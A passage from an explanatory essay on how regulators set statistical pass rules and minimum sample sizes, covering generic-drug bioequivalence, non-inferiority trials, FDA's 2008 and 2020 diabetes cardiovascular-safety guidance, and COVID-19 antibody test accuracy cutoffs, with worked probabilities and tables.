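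The limits apply to the whole interval, so the average has to be much closer to 100% than the limits are. BEBAC gives the example of a drug whose measurements vary by 25% within the same person, tested in a study designed to have a 90% chance of passing if the true ratio is 95%. If the true ratio is 88%, the chance falls to one half. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) cites a survey of twelve years of submissions to the FDA, in which generics differed from the originals by an average of 3.56% in total exposure and 4.35% in peak concentration.

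Power now matters mainly when planning a study. The 2022 draft recommends enrolling enough volunteers for at least 80% power and calls this the applicant's responsibility. The final version, announced in FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), clarified the advice on sample size. As in EPA's newer toxicity test, "power" now means the chance that an acceptable product passes.

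Power calculated after the study does not affect whether a generic passes. BEBAC gives the example of an applicant that plans for 82% power with 40 volunteers. Two drop out, the measurements vary more than expected, and the observed ratio is 92% instead of 95%. The calculated power falls to 51%, but the confidence interval runs from 80.36% to 105.32%, so the generic passes. The applicant was lucky to pass, but the false-pass rate for a product at the limit is still just under 5%.

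The international guideline M13A, which covers ordinary tablets and capsules, still sets one explicit minimum, requiring at least 12 volunteers with usable data when each takes both products, or 12 per group when each takes only one. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both publish this requirement, the EMA in its *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024).

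For most drugs, a study needs far more than 12 volunteers to meet the confidence-interval rule. Shen and colleagues calculated how many it needs for 80% power. The figures below assume that the products differ by about 3%.

| Standard deviation within a person (log scale) | Volunteers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 94 |
| 0.7 | 184 |

The minimum changes the plan only for the least variable drugs. Shen and colleagues report from the same survey that studies usually have fewer than 60 volunteers, with a range of 12 to 170. Some applicants still enrol too few. In *Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them*, a presentation to the industry, Zhang (2026) lists inadequate sample size among the most common causes of failed studies. Under the confidence-interval rule, that mistake mainly harms the applicant.

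FDA makes an exception for highly variable drugs, whose measurements differ by 30% or more within the same person. Applicants may use limits that widen with the variability of the original product if volunteers take that product more than once, so that the study can measure its variability. BEBAC calculates that under one such method, which some jurisdictions allow for peak concentration, a variability of 45% widens the limits to 72.15–138.59%.

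The exception spares applicants very large studies, but it also partly restores the reward for noisy data. In a large enough sample, extra variability widens the limits more than it widens the confidence interval. In its 2022 draft, FDA therefore told applicants to ensure that extreme values did not inflate the variability estimate, and recommended at least 24 volunteers for these drugs.

### Design rules that remain necessary

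The 5% guarantee holds for a single study with a fixed plan. Repeating studies and hiding the failures would break it, but FDA requires applicants to submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failed ones, and asks them to explain each failure.

Zhang describes applicants who changed the plan after a study failed. Some enrolled more volunteers until the results passed, and others added new variables to the statistical model for the same purpose. FDA accepted neither practice. An applicant unsure how many volunteers it needs can use an adaptive design, which sets in advance the rules for adding volunteers and adjusts the statistics to keep false passes at 5%.

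Other design rules address studies that give precise results but can miss a real difference between products. If staff take the first blood sample too late, they may miss the peak for both products, and different peaks can look alike. In one example from Zhang, many volunteers had their highest reading in the first sample, half an hour after the dose. For rapidly absorbed drugs, FDA recommends taking a sample between 5 and 15 minutes after dosing and several more in the first hour.

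The break between doses matters for a similar reason. If some of the first product is still in the blood when a volunteer takes the second, each product's measurements include some of the other, which shrinks the measured difference between them. FDA advises a break of more than five half-lives, where a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug. It also excludes a volunteer's data from any period that begins with a drug concentration above 5% of the peak.

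For studies with food, FDA generally recommends the meal with the greatest effect on digestion and absorption. Its standard breakfast contains 900 to 1,000 kilocalories, about half of them from fat, and the suggested menu includes eggs fried in butter, bacon and hash browns. A light meal might not reveal a difference between the products that a heavy one would, and enrolling more volunteers would not solve that problem.

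### When half the patients skip their treatment

Generic drug studies are relatively easy to control. Volunteers take one dose of each product under supervision, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. Trials that follow patients for months to see whether they recover are much harder to control.

Companies run *non-inferiority trials* to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. They often do so because it would be unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the two treatments excludes a loss as large as the margin. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that does not cover bioequivalence, specifies a 95% interval. In a sound trial, a treatment that is worse by the margin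 or more then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

The margin usually comes from earlier trials of the old treatment against placebo. In an EMA example, those trials give a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 16 points for the old treatment's benefit. A margin of 4 points then preserves at least 60% of the benefit, since (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

Suppose the old drug improves patients' scores by 10 points over placebo and the new one by 5. The new drug is 5 points worse, so it should fail a test that allows a margin of 4. Now suppose half the patients in each group never take their medicine and so get no benefit. The average benefit falls to 5 points with the old drug and 2.5 with the new one, and the difference of 2.5 points is inside the margin.

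The table shows how often the new drug passes, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points in each group.

| Patients per group | Everyone takes the treatment | Half do not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 400 | 0.04% | 56% |
| 1,600 | Under 0.01% | 99% |

With full adherence, a larger trial makes a false pass even less likely. But if half the patients skip their treatment, the estimated difference approaches 2.5 points as the sample grows, and a false pass becomes almost certain. In this example, once adherence falls below 80%, the diluted difference is less than 4 points, and a large enough trial will nearly always pass the inferior drug.

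The same lapse would hurt an applicant who had to show a benefit over placebo. With 100 patients per group, the trial would show a benefit 94% of the time if everyone took the new drug and 42% of the time if half did not. The applicant would then need 400 patients per group to get back to 94%, so it has good reason to keep patients on their treatment. An applicant running a non-inferiority trial has much less reason to do so, and one with an inferior drug has reason not to. Similarly, participants who barely use the AI model in a trial of AI assistance dilute the measured effect.

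Careless measurement can also shrink a difference. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 65%, a gap of 15 percentage points, which exceeds the allowed margin of 10. If staff record the wrong outcome for a random fifth of patients in each group, the recorded cure rates are 68% and 59%, a gap of only 9 points, and the new drug would pass in a large enough trial. Random error in a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, usually does less damage because it widens the confidence interval without shifting the average difference. EMA advises applicants who must show relative efficacy or equivalence to use sensitive endpoints, and not to convert continuous measurements into a count of patients who responded.

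Missing data can have the same effect. Some statistical methods fill the gaps in both groups with values from a single distribution, which makes the groups look more alike. EMA says applicants should not use these methods for the main analysis of an equivalence comparison, and typically should not use them for non-inferiority either.

### Which patients to analyse

Analysing only the patients who followed the protocol would restore the true 5-point difference in the example above if patients skipped their treatment at random. But patients may stop taking a drug because it isn't helping them. Excluding them leaves the patients who did well, which can make a weak drug look better than it is.

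Schumi and Wittes prefer to analyse every patient in their assigned group and to prevent poor adherence through better design and monitoring. When they wrote in 2011, EMA expected a non-inferiority trial to succeed both in an analysis of all patients and in one of only those who followed the protocol. EMA's 2025 draft drops that approach. It says the analysis should typically include all randomised patients, and applicants should generally not default to analysing only those who followed the protocol.

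Including everyone leaves the problem of dilution, so in the draft EMA also asks applicants to decide in advance how to treat events such as switching drugs. A common approach is to count each patient's final outcome regardless of which treatment they ended up taking. EMA rules this out for patients who switch to the other drug in the trial, because the trial would then partly compare a drug with itself. It also warns that if patients on a weaker drug take more additional medicines, their results may become similar to the other group's and hide the drug's weakness. In such cases the agency may prefer an estimate of what would have happened without the extra medicine.

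### Assay sensitivity

*Assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments if one exists. It depends on the patients, the outcome measure and how the trial is run, so a narrow confidence interval does not establish it. A trial can lose it through poor adherence, for example. Schumi and Wittes note that in some diseases even effective drugs do not always beat placebo in a trial. Two drugs may then produce similar results because the trial could not have shown that either worked.

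The most direct check is to add a placebo group. In the adherence example, the old drug would beat placebo by only about 5 points, whereas earlier trials had found a benefit of 10 to 16. Even with 100 patients per group, the 95% interval would typically run from about 2 to 8 points, so the discrepancy would be obvious. EMA considers this three-group design scientifically ideal but acknowledges that giving patients a placebo is often hard to justify when an effective drug exists. A placebo may be acceptable if the disease is short-lived or progresses slowly and delaying treatment would do no lasting harm.

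Without a placebo group, regulators have to rely on indirect evidence. EMA expects the applicant to compare the new trial with earlier trials of the existing drug, looking at that drug's results, the patients' characteristics, departures from the protocol, treatment changes and missing data. The applicant must plan this comparison in the trial protocol. If regulators already have reason to doubt that trials in a disease can distinguish good drugs from bad ones, EMA advises against a non-inferiority trial without placebo. The applicant may then have to show that its drug is better than the existing one.

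FDA has the same concern. Its 2010 draft guidance, finalised in 2016, defines two margins, as Schumi and Wittes explain. M1 is the old drug's full effect over placebo, estimated cautiously from past trials. M2 is smaller and is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. A new drug that loses less than M1 should still be better than placebo if the old drug worked as well in the new trial as in the earlier ones. This condition is called the *constancy assumption*, and a two-group trial cannot test it directly.

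A stricter margin offers some protection. With a margin of 2 points instead of 4, the inferior drug in the example would usually fail even if half the patients skipped their treatment. But if only 30% of patients took their medicine, the drug would appear just 1.5 points worse and could still pass. A stricter margin also requires larger trials for good drugs. To have an 80% chance of passing, a new drug exactly as effective as the old one would need about 392 patients per group with a margin of 2, compared with about 98 with a margin of 4.

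EMA also says that applicants should not choose a wider margin to keep the trial affordable. They should instead acknowledge that a trial of feasible size cannot provide the expected proof. EMA wants the margin fixed in advance and does not accept assumed advantages, such as fewer side effects, as grounds for a wider one.

The choice of comparator matters too. Schumi and Wittes warn against testing a new drug against too low a dose of the old one, and against "biocreep", a gradual loss of effectiveness as each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. Suppose the original drug has a benefit of 10 points and each successor is 3 points worse than the last. With a margin of 4 points and 1,600 patients per group, each successor has about an 81% chance of passing a trial against its predecessor, yet the third successor's benefit is only 1 point.

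EMA does not automatically approve a drug when the interval clears the margin. It also assesses how the trial was conducted, and may treat the comparison as uninterpretable if it doubts the trial's assay sensitivity.

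## Diabetes drugs: from a limit on measured heart risk to a minimum amount of patient exposure

FDA has also moved in the opposite direction, from limiting test results towards setting requirements for test design. In 2008 it set limits on the measured heart risk of new drugs for type 2 diabetes. In 2020 it withdrew those limits and proposed minimum numbers of patients and years of treatment instead.

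FDA approves diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar, which applicants show with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lower HbA1c means less damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but it is a poor predictor of heart attacks and strokes, which cause most deaths among people with diabetes. A drug could therefore be approved for lowering blood sugar even though it harms the heart.

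### Two alarming drugs

In 2005 researchers pooled five trials of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug then awaiting approval. According to a background paper by FDA (2018), 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. The risk ratio was 2.23 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.66). FDA never approved the drug.

Rosiglitazone had been sold in the United States since 1999. In 2007 Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The confidence interval ran from 3% to 98% (Turner, 2020, *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*).

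The intervals were wide because diabetes trials were short and mostly enrolled patients with healthy hearts. According to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020), FDA generally expected only 300 to 600 patients to take a new drug for six months, and 100 for a year. Patients had 18 major heart events across all the trials of one drug, alogliptin. If 18 events were split evenly between two equal groups, the result would be compatible with anything from a 60% reduction in risk to a 2.5-fold increase.

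### The 2008 limits

In guidance issued in December 2008, FDA told applicants to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between patients on the new drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA would generally require another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The agency also recommended some design rules, such as having an independent committee judge each event without knowing who had taken the drug. It did not specify how many patients to enrol.

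The limits determine the size of the trial anyway. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of events, d, and hardly at all on the number of patients. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. The drug passes if

ln(estimated ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√d < ln(limit)

For a 90% chance of passing, the applicant needs

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / [ln(limit) − ln(true ratio)]²

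If the drug has no effect on the heart, the true ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The formula then gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. *Introductory Remarks* (Chong, 2018), a set of FDA slides, lists the same numbers. The last column is based on an assumed rate of 3% of patients having an event each year. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Limit on the upper bound | Events needed | Highest estimate that passes | Patient-years, both groups |
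|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |

The safer a drug is for the heart, the smaller the trial it needs to meet the 1.3 limit. For a drug that cut heart events by 15%, the trial would need to record 233 events, while for one that raised them by 10%, it would need about 1,500. A fixed sample size would require the same number of patients for both drugs.

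The looser limit let patients have new drugs years earlier, at some risk. A drug that truly raised heart risk by 30% would pass the 1.8 limit about 44% of the time with 122 events. Doctors could then prescribe it during the second trial, where it would have only a 2.5% chance of passing the 1.3 limit.

FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound were below 1.8. That combination can arise only with more than about 460 events, and the data would then show a real increase in risk. The 1.8 limit alone would let such a drug pass.

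### Checking the arithmetic against two trials

SUSTAIN-6 tested semaglutide before approval. Its planners wanted at least 122 events and at least two years of follow-up, and they enrolled 3,297 patients. An event rate of about 1.9% a year would have produced 122 events in two years. The actual rate was nearly twice as high, and the trial recorded 254 events. The estimated ratio was 0.74, with an upper bound of 0.95, so the drug met both limits at once.

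SAVOR-TIMI tested saxagliptin in 16,492 patients, followed for a median of 2.1 years, and recorded 1,222 events. The estimated ratio was 1.00. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.12 for that many events, the same bound the investigators reported. The trial had twice as many events as the 1.3 limit required. With the added precision, the maker would have had a 90% chance of showing a benefit if the drug had cut heart events by 17%.

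Companies could also meet the 1.8 limit without a dedicated trial. The maker of dapagliflozin pooled its ordinary trials, which had 178 events in total. The maker of alogliptin used an early look at a large trial in progress, with only 83 events. The estimated risk ratio was 0.81, low enough to keep the upper bound at 1.5 even with a wider 99.5% interval to allow for the early look.

### Why companies enrolled sicker patients

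Applicants needed enough cardiovascular events to meet the limits, not a set number of patients, so they had good reason to recruit people likely to have such events. FDA had already recommended including high-risk patients, and the limits made excluding them very expensive.

Alogliptin's original trials excluded people with recent heart attacks. They recorded 18 cardiovascular events among 4,702 patients followed for six months to a year, a rate of 0.4% to 0.8% a year. Collecting 611 events at that rate would take 80,000 to 160,000 patient-years. For the outcome trial, EXAMINE, the company enrolled only people who had been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina 15 to 90 days earlier. EXAMINE recorded 621 events among 5,380 patients in about 8,000 patient-years. The rates are not strictly comparable, because no independent committee reviewed the events doctors reported in the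 original trials, but that is far from enough to explain the difference.

Recruiting sicker patients filled a gap in the evidence, since such people would take the drugs after approval. But a trial of very sick patients can reach its event target quickly, and a short trial may miss a harm that takes years to develop. Results in people who have just had a heart attack may also not apply to healthier patients with newly diagnosed diabetes.

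### Eight trials and no excess heart risk

By October 2018, companies had completed outcome trials for eight drugs under the guidance, and every upper bound was below 1.3. The intervals in the table have confidence levels between 95% and 98%.

| Drug (trial) | Patients | Events | Average follow-up, years | Risk ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (SAVOR-TIMI) | 16,492 | 1,222 | 2.1 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
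| Alogliptin (EXAMINE) | 5,380 | 621 | 1.5 | 0.96 (0.80–1.16) |
| Lixisenatide (ELIXA) | 6,068 | 805 | 2.1 | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) |
| Empagliflozin (EMPA-REG) | 7,020 | 772 | 3.1 | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
| Liraglutide (LEADER) | 9,340 | 1,302 | 3.8 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| Semaglutide (SUSTAIN-6) | 3,297 | 254 | 2.1 | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) |
| Canagliflozin (CANVAS) | 10,142 | 1,011 | 3.6 | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) |
| Exenatide (EXSCEL) | 14,752 | 1,744 | 3.2 | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |

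Four of the drugs reduced heart events, although FDA had not asked companies to show a reduction. In December 2016, FDA approved empagliflozin for preventing cardiovascular death, the first such approval for a diabetes drug.

The trials also found harms that earlier studies had missed. Saxagliptin raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%, semaglutide was associated with more diabetic eye disease, and canagliflozin was associated with more amputations of toes, feet or legs. None of these harms counted towards the 1.8 and 1.3 limits, but investigators noticed them because the trials were large and long.

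The clean record on heart attacks and strokes has two possible explanations. The new drugs may never have posed this risk, in which case the limits had nothing to reject. Or the limits may have led companies to abandon doubtful drugs before an outcome trial, much as Tetenov's model predicts when testing is expensive. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported fears that manufacturers would cancel drugs with any sign of heart trouble. The eight results cannot show which explanation is correct, because they cover only drugs that companies chose to take to an outcome trial.

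Meanwhile, the original concern about rosiglitazone had eased. FDA restricted the drug in 2010 but lifted the restrictions in 2013, after researchers re-examined a large trial. It ended its remaining special measures in 2015. Turner, who had criticised the 2007 analysis at an FDA hearing, infers that the agency no longer believed it.

### The 2018 vote and the cost of the trials

In October 2018 FDA asked its advisory committee whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even if nothing in its development had raised concern. The committee voted 10–9 in favour. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributed the split more to a confusing question than to real disagreement, and FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) largely support this.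 All the members wanted changes, and most wanted to end the two-step system. Many liked the idea of a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A 1.5 limit would have required about twice as many events before approval as the 1.8 limit, but fewer than half as many as the 1.3 limit.

Cost was the main complaint. The review *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* cites a trial of more than 14,000 diabetic patients that cost nearly $250 million, or roughly $17,000 per patient. Monitoring accounted for 23% of the cost. Robert Heine, who led diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly, had said early on that the guidance might double the cost of a development programme. Robert Ratner of Georgetown University, using a wider count, put the total by 2018 at 26 outcome trials with over 190,000 patients (Healio, 2018).

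Others thought the trials were worth the money. In AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018), Nissen argued that doctors learn things from outcome trials that they would not otherwise learn, and doubted that looser rules would make drugs cheaper. Experts from the American Diabetes Association accepted that the trials added to drug prices but rejected the claim that the trials discouraged drug development.

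### The 2020 draft

In March 2020 FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a four-page draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It contains no uniform limit on heart risk. An applicant should instead submit data from controlled trials with at least:

- 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in phase III
- 1,500 patients who took it for a year or more
- 500 patients who took it for two years or more
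- 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with heart or vascular disease, and 600 over the age of 65

One patient can count towards several of the minimums for illness and age, but at least 1,200 patients should meet one or more of them. FDA still expects applicants to record heart events rigorously and have experts judge them. If there is a particular safety concern, it may also ask for enough relevant events to exclude "a meaningful degree of risk". This would resemble the 2008 approach, but only for drugs that had already raised a concern.

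### What 4,000 patient-years can detect

This much exposure is good for detecting serious side effects that are very rare without the drug. If a drug causes one case of liver failure per 1,000 patient-years, the applicant has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If the applicant sees none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.75 per 1,000 patient-years.

The bound is looser for the smaller groups. If none of the 500 patients treated for two years has a harm that appears only in the second year, that harm could still affect up to 0.6% of patients. The same bound applies to a harm that occurs only in people with kidney disease, since that group also has 500 patients.

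Heart attacks are harder to assess because many patients have them without the drug. The applicant has to compare the rates in the treated and control groups, and the draft sets no minimum size for the control group. The table assumes a control group with another 4,000 patient-years. "Detecting" an increase means finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| Yearly event rate without the drug | Events in both groups if the drug is harmless | Increase the trials can rule out (90% power) | Chance of detecting a 30% increase | Chance of detecting an 80% increase |
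|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 2.8-fold | 14% | 56% |
| 1% | 80 | 2.1-fold | 24% | 85% |
| 3% | 240 | 1.5-fold | 58% | Over 99% |

An event rate of about 1% a year seems realistic for an applicant who does the minimum. If 600 heart patients contribute one year each at a rate of 4%, and the other 3,400 patient-years come from healthier people at 0.5%, the drug group would have about 41 events in 4,000 patient-years. Trials of this size could rule out a doubling of heart risk but would miss a 30% increase about three times in four. Among a million people with the same event rate, a 30% increase would mean 3,000 more heart attacks, strokes and deaths a year.

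With 4,000 patient-years per group, an applicant could miss harms that the earlier outcome trials found. If the patients were like those in SAVOR-TIMI, the applicant would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting saxagliptin's effect on heart failure. The chance of detecting the eye disease seen in SUSTAIN-6, where each group had about 3,500 patient-years, would be a little over 70%. FDA's option to ask for more events would probably not have helped in either case, because nobody suspected these harms beforehand.

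### The argument over the change

The draft's strength is that its exposure minimums help to reveal any common or distinctive side effect, in a wider range of people, before a drug goes on sale. The 2008 limits concentrated effort on heart attacks and strokes, where eight trials had found no excess. The 2008 guidance also recommended including elderly patients and some with kidney impairment, but it set no minimum numbers for either group. The exposure minimums also make the cost of testing more predictable, though industry comments summarised in Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* called 4,000 patient-years unnecessarily large and poorly justified. FDA asked the public whether the number of patients or patient-years mattered more.

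The draft gives applicants less incentive to measure heart risk well. An applicant with imprecise data failed under the 1.3 limit, but one who has reached the draft's 4,000 patient-years has little reason to add more, because further data might reveal a problem and lead FDA to require another trial. A year of treatment also counts the same whether the patient is a healthy 45-year-old or has had two heart attacks, so healthy patients, who contributed almost nothing to an event target, can supply most of the 4,000 patient-years. A harmful drug can meet the minimums as easily as a safe one, so FDA has to decide case by case how much measured risk is too much.

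Competition may fill some of the gap. Scrip's *Diabetes Drug CV Outcomes Trials May Be Needed For Market Success* reported that the committee expected companies to run outcome trials voluntarily to prove a benefit. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro, fits that prediction. In August 2026 FDA approved it for reducing heart events in adults with type 2 diabetes at high risk. *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes* (Smith, 2026) describes the trial behind the approval, which compared tirzepatide with an older drug of proven benefit in 13,299 patients. The risk ratio was 0.92, which established that tirzepatide was not unacceptably worse than the older drug, but not that it was better. A company that expects such a result has a commercial reason to pay for the trial, but a company that suspects its drug harms the heart does not, and the 2008 limits had made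 both produce the evidence.

The draft has never become final. In May 2026, FDA still labeled it "Not for implementation" on its website, six years after the agency withdrew the guidance the draft was meant to replace.

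## COVID-19 antibody tests: accuracy cutoffs with small minimum samples

In May 2020, FDA set both an accuracy cutoff and a minimum sample size for COVID-19 antibody tests, which check blood for signs of past infection. Because the product is itself a test, "kit" below means the product and "study" means the maker's evaluation of it.

A kit's *sensitivity* is the share of people with antibodies who get a positive result. Its *specificity* is the share of people without antibodies who get a negative result. A regulator needs a cutoff for each, because a kit that gave everyone a positive result would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

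### Seven weeks of sales without review

On 16 March 2020 FDA began allowing companies to sell antibody kits to certified laboratories without its review. The maker had to validate the kit, notify FDA, and include a warning in test reports that the agency had not reviewed the kit. Shah and Shuren write in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency allowed this because the kits were not meant to diagnose current infections and early sales would help researchers measure how far the virus had spread.

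Makers had to validate their kits, but they decided for themselves what counted as good enough. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) notes that FDA neither set accuracy thresholds for these kits nor received the validation data. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on kits with an advertised specificity of 97%, but the true figure was close to 20%. According to Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*, 164 developers had kits on the market by the end of April, and some had falsified their data.

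Two senior FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel, later called the March policy "flawed" in a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They wrote that they would not have allowed antibody tests to be sold without review if they had known what would happen.

### The May 2020 rule

On 4 May FDA told commercial makers to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data within ten business days of notifying the agency, or of the new policy if that was later. It also published the accuracy it expected. FDA's *Serology Template for Test Developers*, in its October 2021 version, asks for:

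- at least 30 specimens from people with a confirmed past infection, with 90% testing positive
- at least 75 specimens from uninfected people, with 95% testing negative

Kits that report two types of antibody separately have to meet a sensitivity cutoff of 70% for IgM, which appears early in an infection, and 90% for IgG, which usually appears a little later. These cutoffs are formally recommendations, and a maker may propose another approach.

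With the minimum samples, a kit passes if it detects at least 27 of the 30 positives and clears at least 72 of the 75 negatives. (Clearing 71 would give 94.7%.) The positive and negative specimens come from different people, so the chance of passing both parts is the product of two binomial probabilities:

| True sensitivity | True specificity | Meets 90% cutoff | Meets 95% cutoff | Passes both |
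|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 99% | 12% | 99% | 12% |
| 85% | 93% | 32% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 95% | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 88% |

The rule is good at rejecting kits with both low sensitivity and low specificity, but a kit with high specificity that misses a fifth of past infections (the second row) still passes about one time in eight. In early May, FDA had over 200 antibody kits under review or in preliminary discussions. If 100 of them had been like this, about 12 would have passed by luck.

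Even when a kit truly meets both cutoffs, a positive result can be more likely wrong than right. If 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 5% of them have antibodies, about 45 positives will be correct and 48 will be false. Quartz reported that some outside immunologists considered the May criteria too lax.

### A larger sample or a confidence bound

West and colleagues recommend at least 100 specimens of each kind. Another remedy would be to put the cutoff on a confidence bound, for example by making the maker show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 80%. The table compares the two, looking only at sensitivity:

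| Positive specimens | Cutoff | Detections needed | Passes if truly 80% | Passes if truly 90% | Passes if truly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Point estimate of 90% | 27 | 12% | 65% | 94% |
| 30 | Confidence bound above 80% | 28 | 4% | 41% | 81% |
| 60 | Either | 54 | 3% | 61% | 97% |
| 100 | Point estimate of 90% | 90 | 0.6% | 58% | 99% |
| 100 | Confidence bound above 80% | 87 | 5% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

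Under FDA's original cutoff, raising the minimum sample to 100 specimens would nearly eliminate false passes for kits with a true sensitivity of 80%. But a maker that can choose its sample size may have little reason to test more than 30. A kit with a true sensitivity of 85% passes 32% of the time with 30 specimens and 10% of the time with 100, and even a kit at exactly 90% is slightly more likely to pass with the smaller sample. By contrast, under the confidence-bound rule, the 90% kit's chance of passing more than doubles when the sample increases from 30 to 100.

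Raising the minimum from 75 negatives to 100 would do little to screen out kits with low specificity. A kit with a true specificity of 90% passes 5.0% of the time with 75 negatives and 5.8% with 100. The pass rate is not higher with 75 because rounding up to a whole number of samples makes the requirement 72 out of 75, a 96% cutoff.

Regulators have to consider how many specimens are available when they set the confidence bound. If FDA had required the lower end of the usual 95% interval to be above 90%, no kit could have passed with 30 positive specimens, since even a perfect score gives a lower bound of 88.7%. A kit with a true sensitivity of 95% would have needed about 250 specimens for an 80% chance of passing. That many would have been hard to get early in the pandemic, when specimens were scarce and makers had ten business days to submit their data.

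In March 2021, the FDA added a weak confidence bound. Makers that tested more than the minimum number of specimens could pass with 87% sensitivity if the lower confidence bound was above 74.4%. The corresponding figures for specificity were 93% and 87.8%. A result of 27 out of 30 has a lower bound of 74.4%, so the new option required hardly any more certainty than the smallest acceptable study already gave. With 50 or more positive specimens, any kit that scores 87% clears the bound.

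The change reduced the penalty for collecting more data. With 100 positive specimens, a kit with exactly 90% sensitivity passes 88% of the time under the 87% cutoff, compared with 58% under the original one. A kit with 80% sensitivity passes about 5% of the time, more often than under the original cutoff with 100 specimens but less often than with 30.

### Choosing the specimens

The calculations so far assume that the specimens are a fair sample of the people who will use the kit. But a maker can meet the size rule with specimens that are unusually easy to classify. People who were seriously ill tend to have more antibodies than people with mild infections, so a study of hospital patients usually gives a higher sensitivity.

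Suppose a kit detects 97% of past infections in hospital patients and 80% in everyone else, and that a tenth of its users had been in hospital. Its true sensitivity among users is 81.7%, so it should fail the 90% cutoff. Its chance of passing depends on where the maker finds its specimens:

| Source of positive specimens | 30 specimens | 100 specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users | 17% | 2% |
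| Hospital patients only | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A larger sample helps only if the maker chooses specimens fairly. In its template, FDA asks makers to describe the population the specimens came from, but the section on clinical specimens sets no minimum share of mild cases.

Timing also affects measured sensitivity. Antibodies typically take a week or more to form, so specimens taken soon after infection produce more false negatives. Under the template, makers are asked to break results down by days since symptoms began, and the kit must meet the sensitivity cutoff on specimens taken at least 15 days after symptoms began. This makes studies easier to compare, but a maker can still use only late specimens, so a kit can pass with little evidence of how well it works in the first two weeks.

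A maker could also screen specimens with another antibody test and drop those that test negative. Suppose 100 people have had the virus and the other test finds antibodies in 90 of them. The maker's kit detects 82 of those 90 and none of the other 10. Its sensitivity is 82% if the maker counts everyone and 91% if it counts only the 90. FDA tells makers not to select specimens this way. It also asks for blinding, so that staff don't read a faint line as positive because they know the patient was infected.

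The choice of negative specimens also matters, because antibodies to other viruses can cause false positives. FDA accepts blood collected before December 2019, which is very unlikely to contain COVID-19 antibodies. The test maker can skip separate studies of a list of other viruses if specificity is above 95% and the donors come from a population where infection with those viruses, or vaccination against them, is common. Otherwise it should test at least five specimens for each condition on the list.

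### The government's own evaluation

Government laboratories, mainly one run for the National Cancer Institute, also tested kits for FDA on their own panels of 30 positive and 80 negative specimens, so the results did not depend on which specimens the maker chose. According to Shuren and Stenzel, the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform FDA authorisations.

The government's panels were about as small as the makers' studies, so luck could affect a single government evaluation just as much. But a kit with 80% sensitivity has a 12% chance of detecting at least 27 of 30 positive samples on one panel and only a 1.5% chance of doing so on two independent panels. A kit with 95% sensitivity would still do so on both panels 88% of the time.

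Results published by FDA show how three authorised kits did:

- **Cellex** made the first antibody kit that FDA authorised, on 1 April 2020. The kit detected 23 of 30 positives, or 77%, and the company later withdrew it.
- **Chembio**'s kit detected 23 of 28 positives and wrongly flagged 15 of 80 negatives. If 5% of people had antibodies, only about one in five of its positive results would be correct. FDA revoked its authorisation in June 2020.
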